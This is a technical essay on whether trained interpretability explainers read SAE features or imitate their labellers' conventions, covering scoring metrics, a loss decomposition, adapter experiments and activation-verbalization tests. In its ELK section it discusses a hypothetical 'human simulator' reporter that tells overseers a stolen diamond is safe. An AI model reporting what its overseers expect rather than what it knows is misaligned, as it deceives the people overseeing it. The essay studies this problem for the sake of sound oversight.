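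Puri and colleagues use four scores that help locate the fault in a poor label:

- *Clarity* is high if texts written to fit the label activate the feature more strongly than random texts do.
- *Responsiveness* is high if natural passages that express the labelled concept activate the feature more strongly than other passages do.
- *Purity* is high if the feature's strongest activations occur only on that concept.
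- *Faithfulness* is high if amplifying the feature makes the model write more about the concept.

They applied these scores to Neuronpedia's labels and their own for two Gemma Scope SAEs, using 1,000 randomly chosen features in each experiment.

| Labels | SAE size | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia | 16,000 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| Neuronpedia | 65,000 | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
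| Puri and colleagues | 16,000 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| Puri and colleagues | 65,000 | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.15 |

Puri and colleagues refined their prompt using these same scores, so the comparison between the two sets of labels is not neutral. The pattern within each set is more informative. Clarity is well below responsiveness and purity, and it falls furthest in the larger SAE. Puri and colleagues found a cluster of SAE features with low clarity but moderate to high responsiveness and purity. The labels of these features are close to the right concept but too imprecise for someone to write a text that activates the feature. For example, one feature responds to the expression "under someone's belt" but is labeled "belt".

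Puri and colleagues suggest that larger SAEs split concepts more finely, which makes the exact concept harder to put into words. If so, labels stay about as detailed as usual while the features become narrower. An explainer trained on these labels would learn to use that level of detail by default.

Their other examples of low scores have different causes. One feature reacts strongly to "each" but also to many unrelated words, so even a label that names its main trigger scores poorly. Another responds to several concepts, but its label names only the main one. A third has a label that is too broad. Better wording would fix "belt" and the broad label, but no short phrase will fit the "each" feature.

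The way researchers select labels can also create a convention. Puri and colleagues compared their labels for neurons in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with those of Choi and colleagues, which had slightly higher clarity but much lower responsiveness and purity. Puri and colleagues attribute this to Choi and colleagues' explainer having been fine-tuned on the labels with the best simulation scores. On this account, the explainer learned what kind of label scores well with the simulator.

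### One concept per label

Most labelling methods give a feature a single description. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) notes that many descriptions of SAE features still reflect more than one concept, although SAEs are supposed to separate concepts. It proposes a framework for describing several concepts per feature.

Each feature gets a single description partly because of the prompt. The prompt that Puri and colleagues publish tells the model to analyse all the sentences as one corpus and return "the common concept". It includes an option to answer that there is no concept, but no option to report two.

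GPT-4-turbo labelled one GPT-2 neuron on Neuronpedia "words that indicate personal names or locations". GPT-5, using the same type of prompt, listed two separate patterns: mentions of a particular basketball player and runs of repeated numerals or similar symbols. Neither label has a score, so the longer one isn't necessarily better. But if the neuron responds to both patterns, the first label replaces them with a single category that fits neither well.

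### What activates a feature and what it does

Labels usually describe the text that activates a feature, not what the feature does to the model's output. These can differ. For example, a feature might be active on plural subjects and make plural verbs more likely. Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2025), cited by Puri and colleagues, found that descriptions based on the most strongly activating samples often fail to reflect a feature's influence on the output. Descriptions that combined evidence from activating text with evidence of the feature's effect on the output were more accurate.

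Puri and colleagues found the same trade-off in their own comparison, which included a baseline that describes each feature by the ten words whose probability it raises most. These lists scored higher than Neuronpedia's labels on faithfulness (0.29 against 0.21) but lower on clarity (0.38 against 0.43). The lists give more information about what the feature does and less about when it is active.

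Human annotators don't always follow the input-only convention. In McCann's data, 66 features have one of four labels about output, such as "promotes singular verbs" or "predicts plural verbs". Neuronpedia has also moved away from describing only input. Its *np_max-act-logits* method gives the labelling model 24 tokens around the strongest activation and the ten output tokens that the feature promotes most. Two labels from the same site can therefore describe different aspects of a feature, depending on which method produced them.

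Labels that describe only inputs are a particular problem for vector-reading explainers, because the explainer then has to infer from the decoder direction what the encoder responds to. It could read the feature's effect correctly and still get a lower score for reporting it.

### How many labels are wrong?

Li and colleagues examined 100 of their explainer's descriptions that the judge had rated 0 for similarity to the existing label. They attributed 43.5% of these cases to existing labels that were wrong, noisy or ambiguous, 11% to the judge, 18% to features that activate too rarely to characterise, and 27% to failures of the explainer. They emphasise the 27%, but they also count the rarely active features as explainer errors, which brings the explainer's share to 45%, about the same as the share they attribute to faulty labels.

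To check existing labels, Meng and colleagues inspected 200 randomly chosen features from one large SAE for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. For 155 of them (77.5%), the top exemplars had no sufficiently coherent pattern. Neuronpedia's label was accurate for 23 of the other 45, so only 11.5% of the sample had both a clear pattern and an accurate label.

The sample comes from a single SAE. With 45 coherent features, the accuracy of their labels could plausibly be anywhere from about 37% to 65%, and even 65% would be poor for training data. The 155 features without a pattern are a more basic problem, because any short label for one of them is likely to be very vague or true of only a few exemplars.

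### Random and systematic errors

Errors in labels can be one-off or systematic. The label that mentions algorithms for a feature about contrasts looks like a one-off error, since there is no sign that the labelling model regularly confuses the two. Calling features "place names" when they respond only to cities would be a systematic error if the labelling model did it every time.

Suppose that 100 features each respond to city names. One labeller writes "city names" for 70 of them and 30 unrelated phrases for the rest. Another writes "place names" for all 100. The first makes far worse mistakes, but they are random and mostly cancel out, so an explainer that learns the most likely label for such features will still learn "city names". It will learn "place names" from the second labeller, because that labeller's error is systematic.

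Relabelling the same features can help distinguish random errors from systematic ones. An error that disappears when the same model labels the feature again is random. An error that returns each time but disappears when a different model labels the feature is specific to the first model. Errors that come from the prompt or the choice of exemplars can remain in both cases.

Li and colleagues reviewed only cases where the explainer and the label disagree. This is a good way to find random errors, but it misses descriptions that repeat a labeller's habitual mistake, because those agree with the label. The review therefore can't measure how often the explainer imitates the labeller.

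The filter that Meng and colleagues use has a similar limitation. It doesn't rewrite labels, so it removes clear features whose labels are vague or wrong, along with features that have no clear pattern. The feature-label pairs that pass are more common near the start of the SAE's list, and the 50 checked by hand were generally sound.

Most randomly wrong labels should fail this test, because a label about algorithms doesn't match exemplars of "rather than". But a broad label can pass, since "place names" would match every exemplar of a city feature. Under the filter's instructions, a clear label with "minor overbreadth" scores 4 out of 5 for specificity, which is high enough for the training set. A label that lists two unrelated meanings gets a low score even if each exemplar fits one of them. The filtered labels are therefore more accurate than those in the full corpus, but some can still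 be slightly broad, and they follow the one-concept convention more strictly.

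## Why might training reward convention over reading?

An explainer's loss depends only on the labels, so the explainer can lower it by better predicting what the labeller would write, even where this makes its descriptions less accurate. How much the loss falls depends on how closely the labeller's habits correlate with the feature vectors, which a short derivation makes precise.

### What the loss rewards

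Let p(y | **v**) be the probability that the labelling process (exemplars, prompt and labelling model together) produces the label y for a feature with vector **v**. Let q(y | **v**) be the probability that the explainer gives to the same label. Apart from details of averaging, Li and colleagues and Pepper and colleagues both minimise the expected value of −log q(y | **v**). Since −log q = −log p + log(p/q), the expected loss splits into two parts:

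L(q) = H(Y | V) + average of KL(p ‖ q)

H(Y | V), the conditional entropy, is the uncertainty about the label that remains once the vector is known. The explainer can't change it. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the explainer's distribution q is from p, the distribution of what labellers write. It is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the loss is lowest when q(y | **v**) = p(y | **v**). The truth about the feature affects the loss only through the labels, so an explainer with the lowest possible loss is only as accurate as p(y | **v**).

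An explainer that ignores the vector has to use one distribution for every feature. By the same steps, its best choice is the label prior p(y), with a loss of H(Y). The most that the vector can add is the difference:

H(Y) − H(Y | V) = I(V; Y)

This is the mutual information between vectors and labels, and it can be small even when the vectors are easy to read. Suppose that half the features in a corpus respond to cities and half to rivers, and that the kind can always be determined from the vector. For either kind, the labeller writes "place names" 80% of the time and the specific "city names" or "river names" 20% of the time. H(Y) is then 0.92 bits and H(Y | V) is 0.72 bits, so the mutual information is 0.20 bits. An explainer that tells cities from rivers perfectly gains only that much over one that ignores the vector, although the distinction itself carries one bit. If each explainer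 outputs its most probable label, both write "place names" every time.

High mutual information doesn't guarantee accuracy either. If a labeller always wrote "river names" for cities and "city names" for rivers, the mutual information would be one bit, the maximum here, even though every label would be wrong.

These formulas apply to new features from the same source as the training data, not to training pairs that the explainer has memorised.

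### Fallback and imitation

An explainer that cannot decode **v** does best by guessing from the label prior. Pepper and colleagues observed this prior almost directly when they applied a trained adapter to a vector of zeros and the model generated generic descriptions that resembled the training labels.

An explainer can also fall back on convention only partly. It may detect that a feature concerns code but not what kind of code. It then minimises its loss by predicting the distribution of labels across all code features, and its most probable description is the most common of those labels. This description is harder to recognise as a fallback than a phrase unrelated to code, because it does contain some information about the feature.

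In labeller imitation, the explainer reads the feature but reports what the labeller would have written. Unlike fallback, this failure requires the explainer to decode **v** well, so better access to the vector reduces fallback but can make imitation more exact. Improvement on held-out labels may therefore reflect less fallback and more imitation.

### A shared mistake among 1,000 features

Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 features in ten groups of 100. The labeller describes nine groups correctly, each with its own label. The features in the tenth group respond to city names, but the labeller writes "place names" for all 100.

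Three explainers train on this corpus. One ignores the vectors and gives each of the ten labels a probability of 0.1. Another reads the vectors and gives the accurate label 0.9 every time, which leaves 0.05 for "place names" on the city features. The third also reads the vectors but gives 0.9 to whatever the labeller would have written.

| Explainer | Loss on the 900 | Loss on the 100 | Average loss | Accurate descriptions | Matches with the labels |
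|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the vector | 2.30 | 2.30 | 2.30 | 100 at most | 100 |
| Reads and reports accurately | 0.11 | 3.00 | 0.39 | 1,000 | 900 |
| Reads and imitates the labeller | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 900 | 1,000 |

The imitator has the lowest loss and the highest reference agreement, although it describes 100 features too broadly. Still, most of the improvement comes from reading. The loss falls by 1.91 from the blind explainer to the accurate one, and by only another 0.29 from the accurate one to the imitator. In this example, training rewards reading first, and by much more than it then rewards copying the mistake.

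Random mistakes, by contrast, can make the explainer less confident without changing its most probable answer. Suppose again that the labeller writes "city names" for 70 of 100 city features and unrelated phrases for the other 30, with nothing in the vectors to predict which. An explainer that gives "city names" a probability of 0.9 and spreads the remaining 0.1 over 1,000 other phrases has an average loss of 2.84 on these features. Lowering "city names" to 0.7 and spreading 0.3 over the others reduces the loss to 2.68, so training favours the lower confidence. The explainer's most probable answer is still "city names", which is correct for all 100 features even though the labeller was right about only 70.

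This works only while the correct label is the most common one. If the correct label is "city names" but the labeller writes "place names" for 60 of the features and "city names" for 40, again with no pattern in the vectors, an explainer that outputs its most probable label writes "place names" for all 100 and is wrong on every feature, while the labeller was wrong on 60.

Whether a mistake is systematic also depends on the explainer's input. When the exemplars for a plural-noun feature are scientific passages, a labeller can mistake it for a scientific feature, and an explainer that reads the same exemplars can learn to repeat the mistake. For an explainer that reads the feature's vector, the mistake is closer to random, unless scientific passages appear for most plural-noun features.

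Pepper and colleagues compare the averaging of random mistakes to regression, where a fitted line can be more accurate than the individual points. In one example that fits this comparison, the event-handling feature, which an untrained model described as a small hill, has the label "The assistant should complete a code snippet", which it shares with 50 other features. Only 2% of texts written to fit that label activated the feature, compared with all the texts written to fit a trained adapter's description, "Event listener and callback function definitions in code". The generic label is plainly a habit of the labeller, but the vectors probably don't predict it well, so the adapter didn't learn to apply it here. Pepper and colleagues say they picked this example for effect, though they report others like it.

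### The human simulator

The worry that a model trained on human answers will learn to predict the human predates trained feature explainers. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, analyse it using an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond. The system has a predictor, which forecasts what a camera will show after a given series of actions, and a reporter, which has access to the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. People train the reporter on situations simple enough that they can be confident of the answer.

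Two different reporters could do well in this training. The *direct translator* translates what the predictor has computed about the diamond into human terms. The *human simulator* predicts what a person watching the video would believe. If a thief takes the diamond and makes the camera keep showing it, the direct translator reports the theft, while the human simulator answers that the diamond is safe.

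Christiano and colleagues point out that, as in the 1,000-feature example, any systematic error in the human answers gives the human simulator a lower loss, because it copies the error. They spend most of the report on the harder case in which the answers contain no errors. The two reporters then have the same loss, and the outcome depends on which one training tends to find.

Arbitrary choices in the answers have the same effect as errors. If several answers are equally good but people usually give one of them, a model that predicts that answer has a lower loss than one that gives any of the good answers. Feature labels involve many such choices, since the same feature could be labeled "city names", "names of cities" or "urban place names".

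The analogy is closest for exemplar-reading explainers, which receive much the same evidence as the labeller did, just as the human simulator can use the video that the person saw. A vector-reading explainer has no exemplars. To predict the label, it must first work out from the vector what the exemplars would have had in common, which is most of what reading a feature means. It can therefore add the labeller's habits only after reading the feature, whereas the human simulator imitates the person instead of reporting what it knows about the diamond.

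The data also differ greatly in quality. Christiano and colleagues suggest that if an honest reporter needs 10,000 examples, the data can tolerate an error rate well below 1 in 10,000. In the sample that Meng and colleagues checked by hand, about half of the features with a clear pattern had an inaccurate label. Many of those errors may be random and so less harmful, but anyone training on such labels can't assume that the systematic errors are negligible.

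The diamond problem is hard because people cannot tell whether the answer is right, but researchers can check many feature descriptions. For example, someone who doubts the label "place names" can run the subject model on sentences about rivers and see whether the feature activates. This check doesn't help much with features that almost never activate, where a vector-reading explainer would be most useful. Such checks also have no effect on what the explainer learns unless the trainer runs them.

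The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* considers rewarding reporters for more variable answers but objects that a reporter can use the predictor's state as a random seed. It would then pick a different plausible answer for each state without translating any of them. An explainer could likewise produce varied descriptions by turning differences between vectors into different draws from the label prior. Cross-entropy doesn't reward this, since a confident random guess has a higher expected loss than spreading probability according to the prior, but varied descriptions are still poor evidence that an explainer reads features.

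### Reasons to expect reading anyway

Christiano and colleagues also suggest that if training favours simpler functions, it may favour a direct translator over a human simulator. A human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, while a direct translator needs only the correspondence between human concepts and the predictor's internal state. Their counterexample is a predictor so large and unfamiliar that translating from it requires a more complex function than modelling a person does.

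SAE features look like a fairly easy case by this standard, because each one is a single direction and an explainer that starts as a copy of the subject model already uses nearly the same internal space. This simplicity makes the explainer less likely to learn an elaborate simulation of the labeller, but it gives less protection against learning a few of the labeller's habits. For example, an explainer that can already recognise cities has very little more to learn to label them "place names". The mistakes most likely to survive are those that follow a simple rule, which are also the most systematic.

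Another reason is that the model may already have most of what it needs to read features. Li and colleagues speculate that explainers need few labels because they reuse existing circuits that turn activations into words. In a comparison that supports this, they trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to describe features of the 8-billion-parameter one, using a learned matrix to convert the vectors. When the matrix started from random values, the average similarity to the existing labels was 0.64. When they first trained it on ordinary text to match the two models' activations, similarity rose to 0.74 and the simulation score rose from 0.40 to 0.45. The feature labels were the same in both cases, so the gain came from converting the vectors better, not from more practice with the labeller's style.

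A language model may also already represent much of how labellers behave. Christiano and colleagues observe that a predictor trained on a world with people in it needs a model of how people behave, which the reporter could reuse. They don't want the reporter to learn quickly by sharing the predictor's parameters, because this might favour imitation. The same concern applies to an explainer built from a model trained on vast amounts of annotation and summary. Learning from few labels suggests that the model already had useful knowledge, but this could be knowledge of features, of labellers or of both.

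Pepper and colleagues argue that small adapters have less room for shortcuts than fine-tuned models with millions of trainable parameters. Their simplest adapter treats every vector alike, so it can't store a separate rule for city features. This is a good argument against elaborate imitation, though the frozen model behind the adapter may have tendencies of its own. But it doesn't count against fallback, because the constant vector that the adapter adds is well suited to storing a label prior. Pepper and colleagues call what this vector encodes a "default interpretation prior".

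### Copying style without ability

Older evidence suggests that a model can learn how good answers sound without learning to produce them. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned GPT-2 and first-generation LLaMA models on conversations with ChatGPT. These models had 1.5 to 13 billion parameters and are weak by today's standards. Crowd workers compared their answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts and rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal or better.

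On exam questions, factual questions and programming problems, however, the imitation models did no better than the same models before fine-tuning, and sometimes did worse. Adding more conversations didn't help, but starting from a larger model did. In one example, ChatGPT and an imitation model both explain the difference between two learning algorithms with an overview, a list and a summary, but ChatGPT's answer is mostly correct and the imitation model's is entirely wrong. Gudibande and colleagues conclude that the raters missed such errors because the models had copied ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style.

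This result suggests that an explainer may fall back on convention if it can't make sense of the vectors. Its descriptions could then look right to anyone who doesn't test them, and more labels wouldn't help. The result is weaker evidence about whether explainers imitate their labeller, since the experiment used a mostly reliable teacher and didn't test whether students repeat a teacher's systematic mistakes.

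In the same study, imitation worked better on a narrow task. Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned models only on about 6,000 factual questions and answers generated by ChatGPT, and the models improved greatly on factual questions, approaching ChatGPT's accuracy. Describing features is also a narrow task, so explainers may be closer to this case than to models trained to imitate everything ChatGPT does.

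Later results, including those from Choi and colleagues' small explainer, which outscored its own teacher, also suggest that explainers learn more than the style of labels. Li and colleagues' explainer had an average simulation score of 0.451 on held-out features, against 0.433 for the existing labels, which would be very unlikely if it had learned only that style. But an explainer can outscore the labels by correcting the labeller's random mistakes while still repeating every systematic one.

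## How much of a description comes from the feature?

Researchers can test whether an explainer reads features by changing or removing the feature information and checking how the descriptions change. The simple adapter that Pepper and colleagues trained is a good place to start because it has only two parts to remove, the multiplier α and the constant bias vector **b**.

### What the bias contributes

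Pepper and colleagues trained adapters, with and without these parts, on labels for SAE features from Llama. The table gives the loss per token on held-out labels. The last column converts this loss into the probability the model gave to a typical token of the correct label.

| Adapter | Loss on held-out labels | Probability of a typical token |
|---|---|---|
| None (vector inserted unchanged) | 4.83 | 0.8% |
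| α only | 4.54 | 1.1% |
| α and bias | 1.79 | 17% |
| α, bias and a rank-64 matrix | 1.62 | 20% |

The best adapter lowers the loss by 3.2 in total, and adding the bias accounts for 2.8 of that, or about 85%. The bias is the same for every feature, which might suggest that 85% of each description is convention.

But the figure measures how probable the labels become, and much of that has little to do with their content. An untrained model asked for the meaning of "X" tends to write a long dictionary definition, so it gives a low probability to nearly every token of a short label, including the closing quotation mark. The bias corrects this for all labels at once. For the label "references to city names", learning that labels often begin with "references to" and end after a few words can improve the loss more than learning that this one concerns cities, even though readers care only about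 the cities.

Pepper and colleagues trained a single adapter on features from all 32 layers of Llama, and it did about as well as 32 separate adapters, with hit rates of 65.7% and 64.7%. This fits the idea that the bias works as a general instruction to write a label, because a bias that corrected for the peculiarities of one layer would not have worked for the others.

The 85% also depends on the order in which the researchers added the parts. They added the bias to an adapter that already passed on the vector, so the bias's 2.8 includes any help it gives the frozen model in using the vector. Separating the two effects requires measuring the loss of an adapter with only the bias and no vector. The gap between that loss and 1.79 would show how much the vector adds.

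Pepper and colleagues don't report a bias-only loss, but another of their adapters gives an approximate lower bound. It reduces the vector to four numbers before adding the bias, and its loss was 2.00. A bias alone could hardly do better, because the four-number adapter could have learned to ignore its numbers. Removing the vector from the best adapter should therefore raise the loss from 1.62 to about 2.00 or more. Over a ten-token label, a difference of 0.38 per token makes the correct label about 45 times as probable with the vector as without it.

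The adapters for Wikipedia topics show more directly that the bias's share of the improvement in loss doesn't measure how much of a description's content it supplies. In these adapters the bias accounts for about 80% of the improvement, but the choice of topic comes almost entirely from the vector. Pepper and colleagues also checked whether a description was closer to the correct topic than to any of the almost 50,000 others. For 79.4% of held-out topics, at least one of six descriptions from the simple adapter passed this test, which an explainer that ignored the vector would almost never pass.

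### What the adapter writes about a vector of zeros

If the vector is all zeros, only the bias reaches the model. The adapter trained on Neuronpedia's labels then writes "references to specific locations and their characteristics". The one trained on Goodfire's labels writes "The assistant is providing a list of options or alternatives", and the one trained on Wikipedia topics writes "the Russian composer who wrote the opera Eugene Onegin".

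The first of these outputs is close to "place names". If this adapter described a city feature as "references to specific locations", the description would be roughly right, but also nearly what the adapter writes with no feature at all. The Tchaikovsky example shows that even a specific, confident description doesn't prove that the adapter read the feature.

Still, these outputs don't exactly match the label prior. Pepper and colleagues trained adapters for Llama and two sizes of Qwen on the same Wikipedia topics and descriptions, so all three had the same label prior. Yet when given a vector of zeros, random samples from the Llama adapter lean towards Russian culture, those from the smaller Qwen towards music, and those from the larger Qwen towards science and history. These leanings must come from the models or from accidents of training. Every training vector had length 1, so the loss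 doesn't constrain what an adapter does with a vector of length zero. The outputs give a good idea of what a default description looks like, but they can't show how often an adapter falls back on one when given a real feature.

### Labels in capitals

Pepper and colleagues also tested a convention unrelated to meaning. They converted Goodfire's labels to capital letters, trained a simple adapter on them and had it describe 1,000 features at six strengths. The strength multiplies the vector but not the bias.

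| Strength of the vector | Descriptions in capitals | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 12.6% |
| 0.8 | 99.9% | 28.3% |
| 1.3 | 99.4% | 40.7% |
| 2.1 | 80.1% | 42.8% |
| 3.4 | 16.8% | 38.5% |
| 5.5 | 1.4% | 24.6% |

The content of the adapter's description of the event-handling feature changed with strength. At 0.5, the adapter wrote "THE ASSISTANT IS EXPLAINING HOW TO USE A NEW CONCEPT OR FEATURE", which is close to its default. At 1.3 and 2.1, it correctly wrote "EVENT HANDLING AND CALLBACKS IN PROGRAMMING". At 5.5, it wrote about the prepositions "on" and "at", no longer in all capitals.

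The capitals evidently come from the bias, and the mention of event handling comes from the vector. Past a certain point, a stronger vector overwhelms the model, and both the format and the accuracy get worse. The hit rate is highest at a strength where 80% of the descriptions are still in capitals, so an explainer can follow a convention closely while still reading the feature.

Learning to write in capitals had little effect on this adapter's hit rate. When Pepper and colleagues chose the best of six descriptions for each feature, the hit rate was 60.7%, against 61.8% for an adapter trained on the ordinary labels, a difference well within the margin of error. However, for about 42% of features, the chosen description was not in capitals. Counting only descriptions in capitals, the hit rate was 51.1%. Part of that drop comes from having fewer candidates, since only about four of the six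 descriptions for a typical feature were in capitals.

Capital letters are also the easiest convention for this adapter to learn, because they apply to every label and a constant vector can store them. Calling city features "place names" is a convention that applies only to some features, and this experiment can't show whether an explainer would separate that kind of convention from the meaning as cleanly as it separates capital letters.

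The strength of the vector also affects how broad a description is. For each of two adapters for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, Pepper and colleagues looked at the 20 features on which the detection and generation scores disagreed most about the best description. In 17 of the 20 cases for each adapter, the description with the best hit rate came from a higher strength than the one with the best detection score. They think the bias dominates at low strength and makes descriptions generic, which helps with detection. These are again extreme cases, but they suggest that selecting by detection score tends to favor descriptions that depend more on the adapter's default.

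### Why large adapters memorise labels

The full-rank adapter, which has a large matrix W, had a loss of 0.64 on its training labels but 1.74 on held-out labels. This gap is why it is compared to a lookup table.

A matrix can act as a lookup table if its inputs point in enough different directions. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a matrix can map 4,096 linearly independent vectors to any 4,096 outputs. The training set contains many more vectors than that, so **W** can't store a separate output for each one perfectly. But nearly perpendicular vectors interfere very little with one another, so **W** can still push many of them towards outputs that produce their labels. For these features, the vector serves as a key to a stored label, and the language model doesn't have to interpret it.

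The same kind of adapter worked well on Wikipedia topics. Pepper and colleagues tested two explanations for the difference from SAE features: the topic vectors span few dimensions, or each topic has several labels, while an SAE feature has one. They trained the adapter on topics with one label each, and its loss on held-out topics kept falling. They then trained it on SAE features with six labels each, the original and five paraphrases, and its held-out loss began to rise about a third of the way through the first pass over the data. The number of labels therefore doesn't explain the difference. The number of dimensions probably does, because the topic vectors span only 200, which leaves the matrix with effectively fewer than a million parameters.

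Results on training features can't show whether an explainer reads features, because it can memorise their labels, including any mistakes the labeller made. On held-out features, the full-rank adapter isn't obviously worse than the simple one, whose loss was 1.79, but it does worse when the vectors come from another source. When Pepper and colleagues trained adapters on Wikipedia topics and applied them to SAE features, the full-rank adapter had a hit rate of 22.1%, compared with 39.3% for the simple one and 30.1% with no adapter.

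### The same activations, different training data

An explainer can also read a vector correctly but report only the kind of thing its training labels describe. Pepper and colleagues have relevant results from questions that take two steps to answer. Given the prompt "The author of the novel The Republic was born in the city of", Llama answers "Athens" immediately. Neither the prompt nor the answer mentions Plato, but the model may represent him before it answers.

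They chose 500 prompts for which the model could answer both the full question and its first step without writing out any reasoning. For each prompt, they generated ten descriptions of the activation at each of 32 layers and 20 token positions, and checked whether any named the unstated person or thing.

| Explainer | Prompts with the unstated entity named |
|---|---|
| Simple adapter trained on topic descriptions | 91.0% |
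| Simple adapter trained on SAE labels | 66.4% |
| No adapter | 56.4% |

The two adapters have the same form and received activations from the same model and prompts, so the gap of almost 25 points must come from their training data. Pepper and colleagues noticed that the adapter trained on SAE labels often just named the current word of the prompt. Many SAE features respond to a particular word and are labeled accordingly, so an adapter trained on these labels learns to report words. The other adapter was trained on topic descriptions and learned to report the prompt's topic instead of its wording.

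The test is lenient because each prompt gets 6,400 descriptions and a single mention of the entity counts as success. On prompts where both the topic adapter and the untrained method succeeded, only 4.3% of the topic adapter's descriptions named the entity, compared with 0.4% for the untrained method. The topic adapter also tends to name particular people and works, which gives it more chances to name the right one. The two training sets differ in their vectors as well as their labels, so the labels may not explain the whole gap. Training two adapters on the same vectors with different sets of labels would isolate the effect of the labels.

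The topic test shows a similar pattern. A simple adapter trained on Neuronpedia's labels ranked the correct Wikipedia topic first for 8.7% of topics, but placed it in the top 100 out of almost 50,000 for 44.6%. The adapter must often have got the general subject from the vector, then described it too vaguely to identify the exact topic.

### Weaker, reversed and combined directions

Meng and colleagues also varied the strength of the vector, but they retrained their explainer each time, so it could adapt to a weak signal. At the lowest strength, agreement fell by well over half on the general test set, but only from 80.5% to 44.5% on the features from the beginning of the SAE's list.

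The retrained explainer can probably still read a good deal from a very weak vector, so the 44.5% probably overstates what it can get from convention alone. The explainer always receives the same prompt and writes its most probable next token, so without a vector it would write the same phrase for every feature. For convention alone to explain the score, that phrase would have to match 44.5% of 200 labels, which is unlikely even with a lenient judge. A run at a strength of zero would have measured the contribution of convention, but Meng and colleagues don't report one.

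They also reversed the directions without retraining. The description "lessons learned" became "lesson plan", and "recent events and time" became "dates and years". An explainer that ignored the vector would have written the same description both times. It's hard to conclude more, because these SAE features are never negative, so a reversed direction has no correct description. In one pair of features with related meanings but very different directions, both descriptions changed to "lesson plan", which suggests that the explainer responds to what directions have in common and doesn't just have a phrase for each.

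When Meng and colleagues added two feature directions at once, one for love and enthusiasm and one for coffee, the explainer produced "love of coffee". With directions for exhaustion and for deadlines, it produced "deadlines and exhaustion". The explainer often uses this "one noun and another" form for single features too, so the form may well be a convention even though both nouns come from the vectors. These are all selected examples, and Meng and colleagues give no figures for how often such combinations work.

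### Predicting without the activation

Li and colleagues did train explainers with the activation removed, but on a task that is only related to feature labelling. The subject model reads a sentence such as "Paris is the capital of", and the researchers replace some of its activations with those from "Rome is the capital of". The explainer has to predict whether the answer changes, and to what. It normally receives the sentence, the position and layers of the replacement, and the new activation.

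| Explainer | Qwen's answers predicted exactly | Llama's answers predicted exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Same model as the subject, with the activation | 64.0% | 48.6% |
| Same model as the subject, without the activation | 59.9% | 45.2% |
| The other model, with the activation | 54.1% | 41.7% |

The explainers keep more than 90% of their score without the activation. The activation helps, since the differences are several times the standard error, but the rest of the input is evidently enough for most correct predictions. For example, replacing the activation at a city's name presumably changes the answer more often than replacing it at "the", and an explainer can learn this without seeing the activation.

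Li and colleagues argue that models have privileged access to their own internals, because each model explains itself better than the other model does. In this task, though, the model's own explainer does better without the activation than the other model's explainer does with it, so much of the advantage can't come from reading the activation. Even without an activation, an explainer that started as a copy of the subject model can probably predict how the subject tends to complete such sentences.

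An explainer that reads a feature's vector gets no sentence as input. Without the vector, it would have only the label prior (and perhaps a layer number), so its accuracy would probably fall much more than it does here.

### Does the explainer read the model or the text?

The same problem affects methods that describe activations from a particular text. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) examines whether these descriptions contain anything about the subject model that isn't available from its input. The paper tests Patchscopes, which needs no training, and LIT, which fine-tunes a model to answer questions about activations.

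One common test uses questions about facts, such as the currency of a country named in the text. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues gave the same questions to a model that saw the text but no activations. For Llama, this model averaged 64%, the same as LIT, while Patchscopes averaged 38%. For Ministral, it averaged 68% and LIT 61%. They also trained a model to reconstruct the text from Llama's activations and had an ordinary Llama answer from the reconstruction. This matched or beat LIT on four of six kinds of question and was eight points behind on the other two. The test therefore can't show whether LIT reads the activations, since an explainer that read them perfectly might get the same score.

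In a more informative experiment, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues trained the subject model on biographies of invented people, so that it learned facts the explainer hadn't. When the facts fit the names, so that a person's country was one the name would suggest, LIT named the right country 72% of the time. After the researchers shuffled the facts among the people, it was right 3% of the time. In a version where the facts were invented too, both methods scored zero on all six kinds of fact, although the subject model had learned them.

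In the reverse test, they taught the explainer facts about invented people that the subject model knew nothing about. The activations couldn't contain these facts, but LIT still answered correctly 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the kind of fact. Each kind had at most ten possible answers, so some of the correct answers were guesses, and the rest must have come from the explainer's own knowledge.

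This critique applies only partly to feature labels. A decoder direction has no source text, so a vector-reading explainer can't do well by reconstructing that text. But in the experiment with shuffled facts, the explainer apparently read a name from the activations and then reported what usually goes with such a name. An explainer of features could likewise read that a feature has something to do with places and then write what labels usually say about places. The risk is probably greatest for features that the label corpus doesn't cover. All these experiments used models of about 8 billion parameters, and larger explainers may do better or worse.

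Some later work tries to separate what comes from the activation from what the explainer adds. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026), one model reconstructs the source text from an activation without seeing any question, and another answers questions from the reconstruction alone. If an answer is wrong, a person can check whether the detail was already missing from the reconstruction. With a Llama subject model, this method scored 0.61 overall, compared with 0.49 for the best earlier method tested. It makes invented details easier to trace, but it recovers the input text, which Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues don't count as privileged information.

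Tests are more useful when the answer isn't in the text. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) works with natural language autoencoders, in which one model describes an activation in words and another rebuilds the activation from the description. It applies these explainers to twelve models trained to hint at a secret word, such as "moon", without ever saying it. The explanations name the word at 14% to 27% of positions, depending on the model, so they can't simply be repeating the text. However, a model that saw only the text might still guess the word from the hints.

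*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses a stricter control. Its vectors combine the activations of the given words in an analogy, and it tests whether the explanation names the missing word. In "France is to Paris as Japan is to…", an explainer could name Tokyo from the activation of "Japan" alone. The researchers therefore also had the explainer describe the third word's activation by itself, and counted only analogies for which that description never named the answer. The controls indicated that the missing word came from the combined vector and not from the input words.

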